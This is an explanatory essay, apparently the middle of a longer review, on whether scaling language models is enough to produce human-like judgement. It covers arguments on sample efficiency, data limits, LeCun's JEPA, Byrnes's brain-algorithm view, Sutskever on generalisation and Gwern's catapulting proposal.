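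Sutton may not belong with them. Patel, who has interviewed him, describes him as unconvinced by language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a machine with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and practice environments to learn Excel.

### From prediction to judgement

Gwern also explains how judgement could emerge from predicting text. Accurate prediction depends on regularities of every kind, larger networks can find rarer ones, and good judgement consists largely of rare regularities. If these claims are true, networks should acquire judgement as they get larger.

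To show what a model learns by predicting text, he follows one through training and measures its error as the compressed size of the text, in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Once the model has learned which words occur together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely, the error falls below 3. At around 2, sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People score about 0.7. The remaining gap between the model and people includes mistakes such as ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a character who is alive in one paragraph and dead ten sentences later.

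Training rewards any regularity that improves prediction, but the reward can be minute. In one of Gwern's examples, a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, the model has to choose between "he" and "she". Guessing adds one bit of loss, or 0.014 bits per character, and the mistakes that matter most for judgement come up far less often than pronouns. Gwern himself lists this among his reasons for doubt. There might not be enough text in the world to teach the subtler regularities, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning those regularities. Text also records many bad decisions, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too.

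Even if a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, we can't infer from this how close a real model will get. *larger language models may disappoint you* makes this objection and points out that enthusiasts fill the gap by extrapolating that because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, the next model should be smarter again. Gwern's own extrapolation was fairly modest. He estimated that a thousand times the computation of GPT-3 would lower the loss by about 28%, which he did not think would reach human level.

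The claim that larger networks find rarer regularities depends on an explanation of how networks move from memorising to understanding. Gwern pictures a large network as a huge collection of smaller models. The ones that memorise examples or use shortcuts develop first, because they are simple. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need. But it can't store every sum on the internet, so after enough examples the procedure predicts better than the memorised sums and replaces them.

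In this account, the amount of data matters as much as the size of the network. A larger network can memorize more sums, so adding parameters without adding data might even delay the switch to a general procedure. The experiments by Morris and colleagues fit this account: more data improved their models' predictions of unseen text only once the models had nearly reached their capacity to memorize. Gwern cites a similar result from video games. Programs that trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while programs that trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

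Amodei gives much the same explanation for the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text, and getting better at that did not help much with other kinds of writing. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a wide sample of the web, generalised broadly. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that what a pretrained model learns also depends on how well the training procedure can transfer information from the data to the weights. Larger networks therefore seem to find rarer regularities, but only if their training data also become larger and more varied.

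The weakest step in the argument is the claim that judgement consists of such regularities. Gwern defends it by arguing that almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk down the stairs, and that people differ mainly in rare choices, some of which take seconds and have consequences for decades. A small improvement in average prediction could therefore be worth a lot if it improves those choices. However, he also says that the rarest problems may offer too few examples for a learner to do more than memorise the answers, and that general skill comes from problems that are similar, but not too similar. Judgement is needed where there are few familiar examples, so the argument works only if skill learned from these moderately similar problems carries over to the rarest ones.

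Amodei puts the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and his main remaining uncertainty is also about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He told Patel that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited. Amodei can see unpublished results, but he also runs a company whose value depends on the answer. Forethought, a research group, is not sceptical about AI either and expects progress to accelerate sharply.

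Even if models can learn judgement from data in this way, a falling loss does not show when they will. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that average loss leaves out information that helps predict a model's performance on a particular task. Performance on some tasks improves steadily as models grow, while performance on others gets worse. The smooth curves used to argue for scale describe the average, and judgement could follow a different pattern.

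### The argument about sample efficiency

The hardest fact to reconcile with the view that scale is enough is how much experience machines need. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and 13,300 years of games against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche argues that most of this difference has ordinary causes.

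One cause of the gap in learning speed is that people compare a trained human with an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent almost two decades learning to see, move and predict what others will do, and was born with some useful expectations and drives, such as curiosity. A new network starts with none of this. A network that has already learned a lot can also learn new things quickly. For example, a leading language model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

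Small model size is another reason AI systems need so much data. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. That is several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses, and Knoche suspects that carmakers have to make up for it with billions of miles of driving data. Developers of language models have used data wastefully for a different reason, which is that until recently more text was cheaper than the extra computation needed to learn more from each page.

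Knoche does not claim that size alone is enough, because he thinks language models also lack a world model, which brains probably have. A world model would let them try out actions and learn from the imagined results. He expects most ways of closing the gap to use more computation for each example, so he rejects AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's guess that a single gaming graphics card could train a system as capable as a person. He also rejects the opposite conclusion, that human-level AI is far off because machines are missing some major ingredient.

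In the comments, Byrnes replied that his point holds even in a fair comparison. He argued that no general learning algorithm that exists today would drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. If one could, he said, the self-driving companies would have done this already, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

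Knoche agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training world models, but argued that models' small size is also a major obstacle. His example was EfficientZero V2, a system that learns to play video games by planning inside its own model of the game. He gave 60% odds that a much larger version could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, if it had over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

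Byrnes is right that nobody has a working recipe, but that does not show that the missing part is large. Knoche identifies several plausible causes but does not estimate how much of the gap each explains, so together they may not explain all of it.

Another commenter on the post was more confident about size and expected models to grow from ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion. The commenter predicted that data centres able to handle such models would be widely available in three to five years, and that human-level AI would probably follow even with today's methods, as long as training included reinforcement learning. Without a further breakthrough, though, that AI would still be slow to learn deep new skills. The ten trillion figure is itself a guess, based on the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A quadrillion parameters would be about six times the number of synapses that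 Tang and colleagues estimated for the neocortex, so if anyone builds a model that large, a remaining gap in judgement will be much harder to blame on too few connections.

### The capability trend

The best evidence for scale is how steadily models have improved. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many standard tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and an update from September 2026 put the rate at 14. That month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and the third-place model had 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A year's progress is therefore more than three times the gap between first and third place.

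Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of alternatives to large language models, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei says that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive ability as computing power grows. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026) reports that by September he was calling AI's growth a warning sign that the industry should slow down.

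But a steady trend does not show what caused it. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had started from a smaller model and put more of its effort into post-training. The comparison is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation again. Still, it is evidence against the idea that improvement comes only from larger models or training runs.

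Much of the new effort went into reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that on some tests they brought as large an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2020, Gwern named Ilya Sutskever as one of OpenAI's believers in scale. Sutskever now thinks the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025, and the publication Transformer quotes him as saying that the field has gone back to research, "just with big computers".

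Amodei says reinforcement learning scales in the same way as pretraining. He points to published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each equal gain requires multiplying the training time by the same factor. If increasing training from 10 days to 100 adds 20 points, adding another 20 requires increasing it to 1,000 days. Steady gains can therefore require rapidly growing budgets.

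Glenn Lockwood, commenting on a January 2026 essay by Amodei, says people have reinterpreted scaling laws much as they once reinterpreted Moore's Law so that it would still hold. He is partly right, because laws about pretraining loss don't cover reasoning models. But Amodei had already included learning through interaction with a rich environment in his 2017 memo, so he did not add reinforcement learning after the fact.

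The trend supports the broad claim that large budgets for computation, spent on whatever training methods work, keep producing better models. That claim could still turn out to be wrong if, for example, Byrnes trained a human-level system on his gaming card, because the method would then have mattered far more than the budget. The trend offers much less support for the claim that the same method will suffice if the model is large enough.

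### The limited supply of text

Larger models have usually needed more training text, and the supply is limited. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with a quadrillion parameters would need 15.5 quadrillion tokens, nearly 400 times the largest training set that Knoche lists for an open model. Forethought thinks the shortage of good text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good text. Reinforcement learning made up for the smaller gains from pretraining.

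Models can learn more from the same amount of text. Repeating the text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much. Knoche also describes a method by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to turn one document into another on the same theme and added the results to the training data. On question-answering tests, this gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on patterns from simple grid simulations, which contain no language. It then learned language up to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

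*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* goes further and argues that data quality and the number of training steps limit language models, while the amount of data does not. High-quality data is harder to get for models meant to surpass people. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. But once a model is better than the experts, it can learn little from their demonstrations.

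Forethought replies that models can produce better examples than people can. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and reinforcement learning exploits this. A model can also think for longer than usual and then learn to reach the same answer faster. But models often learn less from generated text than from human text, and with current methods, training on generated text alone often gives worse results than training on a mixture that includes some human text. Checking is also easiest in mathematics and programming. For decisions that call for judgement, there may be no reliable check, or the outcome may take years to become clear. Generated data will probably help least with these decisions, even though they are where the case for scale most depends on it.

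Forethought expects that AI systems will overcome the shortage mainly by becoming good enough at AI research to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. If they do, large amounts of computation will have helped to find the algorithm, but machines will have closed the gap by learning in a different way.

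## The case that a different kind of learning is needed

Forethought expects AI systems to invent a more efficient way of learning. Other researchers think people will have to find it first, because language models won't reach human-like judgement with the present method, however large they get. These researchers disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is prediction in abstract terms, while Steven Byrnes thinks it is the brain's own learning algorithm. Ilya Sutskever points to how badly models generalise. Several critics with backgrounds in cognitive science say that people build models of causes and parts, which they can recombine in new situations.

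### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), and in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

LeCun's objection concerns what the models predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of what is in the frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. A network that has to fill in pixels uses capacity on these details. In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a description of the missing part that can omit them.

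Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, explain how Meta's video version learns:

1. The computer cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors, which serve as the description.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the gaps, and predicts the vectors that belong there.
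4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the difference smaller.

In symbols, training minimises

| P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

where x is the clip with gaps, y the complete clip, m the positions of the gaps, E the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the copy. The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only at the gaps.

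This has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every block the same vector, so the predictor is always right but the network learns nothing. To avoid this, the method sets the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's earlier weights instead of training them directly, so the targets change only slowly.

The encoder had about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Watching video does not teach a model what its own actions would do, so the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the arm's position in each frame but not what task it was attempting or whether it succeeded. The predictor learned from this data how a given movement changes the encoder's description of the scene.

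To use the robot, the researchers supply a photograph of the result they want. The computer runs 800 possible movements through the predictor, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph's description, and draws new candidates near them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each one. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded movements.

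| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo started from more than a million recorded robot runs, while V-JEPA 2 used 23,000. Cosmos, another model used for comparison, plans by generating video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2's results are good for a robot in an unfamiliar room. But it succeeded more often at moving a cup to a new place than at just grasping one, which suggests that the percentages are rough because there were so few attempts.

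The researchers also helped the robot by supplying two photographs of intermediate stages, as well as the final one, for the pick-and-place tasks. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. People avoid much of this difficulty by planning in large steps, such as "drive to the airport", and filling in the details later. LeCun wants to stack JEPAs that work at different timescales, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't do this. One participant in the online discussion between Byrnes and Knoche pointed out that language already describes actions at every timescale, so language models may have an advantage in this kind of planning.

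V-JEPA 2 also outperformed a much larger system that uses a different method. In a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, the smallest version of V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, had the right action among its five best guesses 32.7% of the time. The previous best system, built on a language model with eight billion parameters, about 27 times as many, scored 27.6%. But LeCun's method benefits from scale too. Enlarging V-JEPA 2 to a billion parameters raised its score to 38%, and more video and longer training improved its results on other tests.

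AMI Labs has shown much less. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that the company had no product or research results when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive said it was not the kind of company that can release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September, its head of world models still described it as in a research and building phase, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

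VL-JEPA, which LeCun and his collaborators published in December 2025, handles images and text with 1.6 billion parameters. LeMagIT reports that it performs about as well as the best comparable models with two billion parameters, which is a modest result, but needs 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

In May 2026, LeCun and two colleagues proved that a newer version, LeJEPA, can recover the hidden variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the hidden variables must follow a bell curve, and the data must cover the possible states fairly evenly. When a simulated two-joint arm explored all its positions, the network's description accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the arm was pursuing a goal, the figure never exceeded 50%. This is a difficulty for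 a theory of how animals learn, because animals usually move with a goal.

*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero went further in October, claiming that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Even if that is right, having a better picture of the world doesn't mean a model can use it. No JEPA system that LeCun's group has published can write software, draft a contract or answer questions across many subjects as a leading language model can. Supporters hope that JEPAs could one day predict the effects of abstract actions, such as entering a new market, but Transformer presents this as a theoretical possibility.

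LeCun has also underestimated how much everyday physics text can teach. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within two years, chatbots were answering such questions correctly, though answering a question is easier than guiding a robot's gripper.

### The brain's own algorithm

Byrnes, who guessed that one gaming graphics card could train a system as capable as a person, argues that the brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has found yet. He gives several reasons to think it differs from anything in a language model.

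Byrnes starts with the cortex. Its tissue looks broadly similar in the regions that handle vision, language and planning, and in people born blind, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. Byrnes and many others take this as a sign that much the same learning procedure operates throughout. He adds that the small circuits that recur across the cortex look nothing like the layers of a Transformer. The similarity across regions is good evidence for a general procedure, but the difference from Transformers is weaker evidence that the procedure is a different one, since very different circuits can carry out the same computation.

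Byrnes also argues that the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning, meaning that it predicts what an action would lead to and chooses based on that prediction. For example, you can decide not to insult your employer without having tried it. A model-free system learns only from the scores of its actual attempts. Knoche points out that the reinforcement learning used to improve language models is largely model-free.

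Model-based learning may hardly matter for programming because, as another commenter observed, running a program often takes less compute and is more accurate than having a large network predict the result. It matters more when a real attempt is slow, expensive or impossible to undo, as is true of many decisions that call for judgement.

Knoche thinks imagined practice may explain part of why people need so little experience. Byrnes doubts this. When people replay an event in their heads, he says, they stop paying attention to their surroundings, so the replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. When asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, he called the idea implausible but did not give his reasons there.

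Byrnes's most original argument is that brains do not truly imitate. When the word "Paris" appears in a language model's training text, training directly makes the model more likely to produce "Paris" in that context. Hearing a word has no such direct effect on a child, who has to want to say it and then work out how to move her tongue. If he is right, language models get much of their ability by copying what people have already worked out, while people can work things out without anyone to copy, as humanity did when it developed language, mathematics and industry.

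Byrnes makes a separate claim about the gaming card, which he says he bases mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do and less on sample efficiency. A rough calculation shows why the idea isn't absurd. If each of the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex receives one spike a second, there are 164 trillion events a second. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 80 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second.

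Memory is a bigger problem. The card holds 24 gigabytes, while the neocortex would hold about 20 terabytes even at one bit per synapse, more than 800 times as much. But the estimates of what a person demonstrably learns, between 0.1 and 0.8 gigabytes, would fit easily. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if the brain uses its storage very wastefully and the skills missing from those estimates are fairly compact. A commenter on Knoche's post doubted that enough parameters would fit and said that one card might need years or decades to train an adult mind.

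Byrnes concedes that it is coherent to think brains resemble language models with 100 trillion parameters, which would explain both why brains learn from less data and why today's smaller models fall short. He rejects this view because of the differences he lists and because brains keep learning throughout life. But the list doesn't show which differences matter, and Byrnes can't show that the algorithm would do better than a very large language model until somebody builds it.

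### Generalisation and the value function

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he called this a fundamental problem. His argument carries some weight because he helped bring about the age of scaling at OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024.

He was trying to explain why models do so well on tests and still make baffling mistakes. A model fixes one bug in a program but introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model fixes it and brings back the first.

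Sutskever compared this with two students. One spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

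Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us much for them, and people still learn them well. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge.

Sutskever also thinks emotions may be part of what makes people effective. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how well things will turn out from the current position. A chess player who loses her queen for nothing knows right away that she has blundered. Without a value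 function, she would have to finish the game to find out. Similarly, a model that abandons a hopeless line of reasoning after 1,000 steps could learn from that before its final answer is scored.

Transformer points out that Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to learn value functions in the 1980s, years before neuroscientists recognised the same method in the brain's dopamine system. Sutskever thinks value functions make learning faster, but that a system could learn the same things without them, given more time. He doesn't claim that they solve the main problem. When Patel asked what would make models generalise as people do, Sutskever said he had ideas but could not discuss them freely.

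Sutskever's remedy is therefore the vaguest of those proposed, though his diagnosis fits much of the evidence. The newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since shortened the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is hard to dismiss such a model as a student who has merely memorised the techniques. The same issue says that AIs remain remarkably bad at writing. Sutskever would expect models to be less skilled at writing than at mathematics, because a computer can check a proof but not whether an essay is good. Human mathematicians may write badly too, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that models generalise worse than people.

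### Causes, parts and rules

The oldest of these arguments comes from cognitive science. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between recognising patterns and building models that explain what causes them. One example is the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer, although it had practised for about 924 hours and he had practised for about two. People who know the game can also pursue a new goal straight away, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have had to train again.

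Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge and abilities people already have when they start the game. Even infants expect objects to be solid and other people to have goals. People explain events by their causes and build new ideas from familiar parts, and earlier learning makes later learning faster.

A program that Lake and two colleagues published in 2015 shows how this could work in a machine. It represents a handwritten character as a short procedure for drawing it, using strokes and the relations between them. Shown a single example of an unfamiliar character, the program infers how someone probably drew it, then looks for the same procedure in other drawings. It chose the wrong match 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for an ordinary deep network. But the researchers had to decide in advance that characters consist of strokes. Sutton's *The Bitter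 Lesson* warns against this kind of built-in knowledge, and nobody has extended the program to nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model can handle.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, proposed a definition of intelligence to match this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some of his weights, the formula is

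intelligence = average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are what the system already has built in that helps with the task, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution goes beyond what the practice examples required. Chollet defines all three using the length of the shortest possible program, which no computer can calculate in general, so the formula is more a guide than a working test. Its main consequence is that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill on a known task by adding enough built-in knowledge or practice, without making the system more intelligent.

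This measure is hard to apply to language models. They score badly whether pretraining counts as experience or as a prior, because they have read trillions of tokens. But if it counts as a prior, it seems fair to count what evolution gave people too, and nobody knows how much that is. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need only simple priors, such as objects and counting, and made each puzzle new. These became the ARC-AGI tests.

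The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack rules that apply to every possible input. In his simplest example, a network is trained to repeat binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When given 1111, the network outputs 1110, whereas a person would say 1111. The last input was always 0 in training, so backpropagation computed a slope of zero for the weights leading from it and never changed them.

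A Transformer applies the same weights at every position, which largely avoids this failure. Marcus accepts that networks are useful but wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In a July 2025 essay, he claimed that the field had started to do this without admitting it. His evidence was that leading models could now write and run computer code, which uses the symbols and rules he had called for, and that they did better with it than without. He sees the recent progress as support for his position and denies that scale alone produced it.

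### Scale or a changed recipe

Believers in scale answer all of these critics by arguing that people have repeatedly declared an ability to be missing, only for a larger model to show it.

People who argue that scale is enough are right in at least one important case. In 2017, Lake and colleagues listed learning how to learn among the ingredients missing from AI. Three years later, GPT-3 could do a version of this, with few changes from GPT-2 apart from its size.

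Other cases are less clear:

- **Learning a game quickly.** In 2021, EfficientZero, the forerunner of the system in Knoche's driving example, beat the median human benchmark across 26 Atari games after two hours of play, about as much practice as the professional gamer had. Its planning inside a learned model is close to what Lake and colleagues had recommended.
- **Recombining familiar parts.** In 2023, Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small, standard Transformer on a long series of invented languages, each with its own words and rules. It then interpreted new combinations about as well as people did, at roughly 80%. The network was ordinary and small, and only the training had changed. It still failed on kinds of combination that it had not practised.
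- **Adapting to new puzzles.** In December 2024, Chollet called OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a genuine breakthrough on his tests. He added that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same result, because o3 could search for a solution while it worked on the puzzle.

These four examples count equally against the view that neural networks can never acquire such abilities and the view that scale alone produces them. Three of the four needed a new way of training or using a network, and in two of those three, the change resembled what critics had asked for. The next missing ability may not require another new method, but because methods kept changing in the past, past progress is poor support for a forecast that assumes they will stay the same.

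Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has taken roughly this middle position. In December 2025 he said that his company put about half its effort into scaling and half into new ideas, and that he would bet that both are needed. He said scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key part of human-level AI, and might be all of it. At Davos in January 2026, he said one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. The candidates he named were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

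That hedge is sensible but hard to test, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a breakthrough. People could cite almost any successful new training method as confirmation afterwards.

Several new laboratories are trying to develop different ways for AI to learn. Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, estimates that people need 100,000 to a million times less data to learn than current models do, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continually. Tworek says he left OpenAI because it no longer prioritized this kind of fundamental research.

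*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. The company had no product, and the only concrete work Stanciuc describes is its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. Getting more out of each chip would not reduce the amount of data a model needs, though one of the founders may well be right in saying that a 10% gain would be tremendously valuable.

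## Whether more connections can make up for less experience

The new laboratories hope to reduce the amount of data a model needs by changing how it learns. Making models larger might be simpler. Larger models learn more from each token than smaller ones, and Knoche attributes part of the gap to the small size of today's models. If size is most of the problem, adding parameters would nearly close the gap without a new learning method.

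### Hinton's contrast

In a 2014 question session on Reddit, Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Language models get far more experience per connection. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 on about 15 tokens for every parameter.

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton said that a brain has 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion, as Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that its learning algorithm, backpropagation, might be a "much better learning algorithm" than ours. He repeated the argument on *60 Minutes* that October.

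The size of GPT-4 is a guess, but Hinton is very probably right that models hold more facts per connection than brains do, since the estimates in bits are tens of thousands of times higher for models.

It is less clear what this implies about the algorithm, because the two learners have not had the same experience. Even if a brain used backpropagation, it would hold few facts per connection, because people read and hear relatively few facts. A fair comparison of the algorithms would require giving both learners the same material and the same number of connections, which nobody can do with a brain.

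Packing a lot of knowledge into few connections is also a different ability from getting a lot of skill out of little experience. A company has plenty of text but pays for every parameter each time the model runs, so it wants dense packing. An animal with trillions of spare synapses has little need to save space, but it has to learn from little experience because mistakes such as falling off a cliff can kill it. Hinton's comparison is good evidence that backpropagation packs knowledge densely, but almost no evidence about whether it learns well from little experience, which is what matters here.

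Hinton partly addressed the second. Like Knoche, he argued that a trained model picks up new things quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student. But that does not explain why pretraining takes so much text.

### Gwern's proposal: large networks that forget

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern suggests how a surplus of connections might turn little experience into good judgement. Language models can reproduce whole pages after training on them once, yet they make baffling mistakes on simple problems. People forget most of their childhood and can't say which way Lincoln faces on the American penny, but they generalise much more reliably. Gwern proposes that these facts are connected, and that people generalise well because their brains are far too large for the data and don't stop at memorising it. He rates the idea as "unlikely".

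The proposal depends on two effects seen in artificial networks. One is double descent. Suppose we fit a formula to ten measurements that roughly follow a smooth curve. With three adjustable numbers, the formula captures the general shape. With ten, it can pass through every point exactly, but only one such curve exists, and it may swing wildly between the points, so its predictions get worse. With 1,000, countless curves pass through all ten points, and a fitting method that keeps the adjustable numbers small will produce a smooth one, so predictions improve again. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed the same pattern in several kinds of neural network, including Transformers. As the networks grew, their results got better, then worse, then better again.

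A network with far more parameters than training examples does not necessarily overfit. Overfitting means matching accidental details of the training examples so closely that the network does worse on new cases, and whether it happens depends on the training. Careful regularisation, which discourages too close a fit, often eliminates the rise in error on new cases at intermediate network sizes.

The other effect is grokking. Researchers at OpenAI trained a small network on a simple arithmetic problem. It soon got every training example right but nearly every new one wrong, so it had only memorised the answers. They kept training it, and much later it began to get new examples right too.

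The usual explanation involves weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Memorising many answers requires large weights, while a general procedure can produce the same answers with smaller ones. Both fit the training examples, so the loss alone doesn't favour either, but the constant shrinking makes the memorised answers harder to maintain. The network eventually shifts to the general procedure.

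Grokking in this form is impractical for a language model, because training it until it had memorised its whole training text, and then for far longer, would take an enormous amount of computation. Gwern proposes getting the same result faster with larger steps. The learning rate sets the step size. In the worked example of backpropagation it was a hundredth, so each weight changed by a hundredth of its slope. A small learning rate lets a network settle into the nearest solution, which is usually memorisation plus shortcuts. A very high one pushes the network out of any solution that works only with precise weights. General solutions tolerate imprecise weights, so the network is more likely to stay in one of those. Gwern calls this catapulting, after a 2020 paper on large learning rates.

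His recipe for a language model has three parts:

- The network should be dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, and should have more than 10 trillion of them, possibly more than 100 trillion. It should also be deep rather than wide, because he thinks wide networks memorise more.
- The training text should be tiny, about 100 million words, and as varied as possible, with repetition filtered out so that there is little to gain from memorising.
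- The learning rate should swing repeatedly between high and low values, perhaps with strong weight decay as well.

He expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training. It would know few facts and do badly on ordinary tests, then improve suddenly on many tasks at once.

Gwern supports this mostly by pointing to resemblances between brains and neural networks. Children go through phases of odd mistakes before they master something, much as a network's loss jumps each time the learning rate rises. Sleep may shrink synapses across the brain, which would be a biological version of weight decay. Kim Peek remembered every book his parents read to him from before the age of two, but could not explain common proverbs. Gwern thinks the brains of savants like him learn the way language models do.

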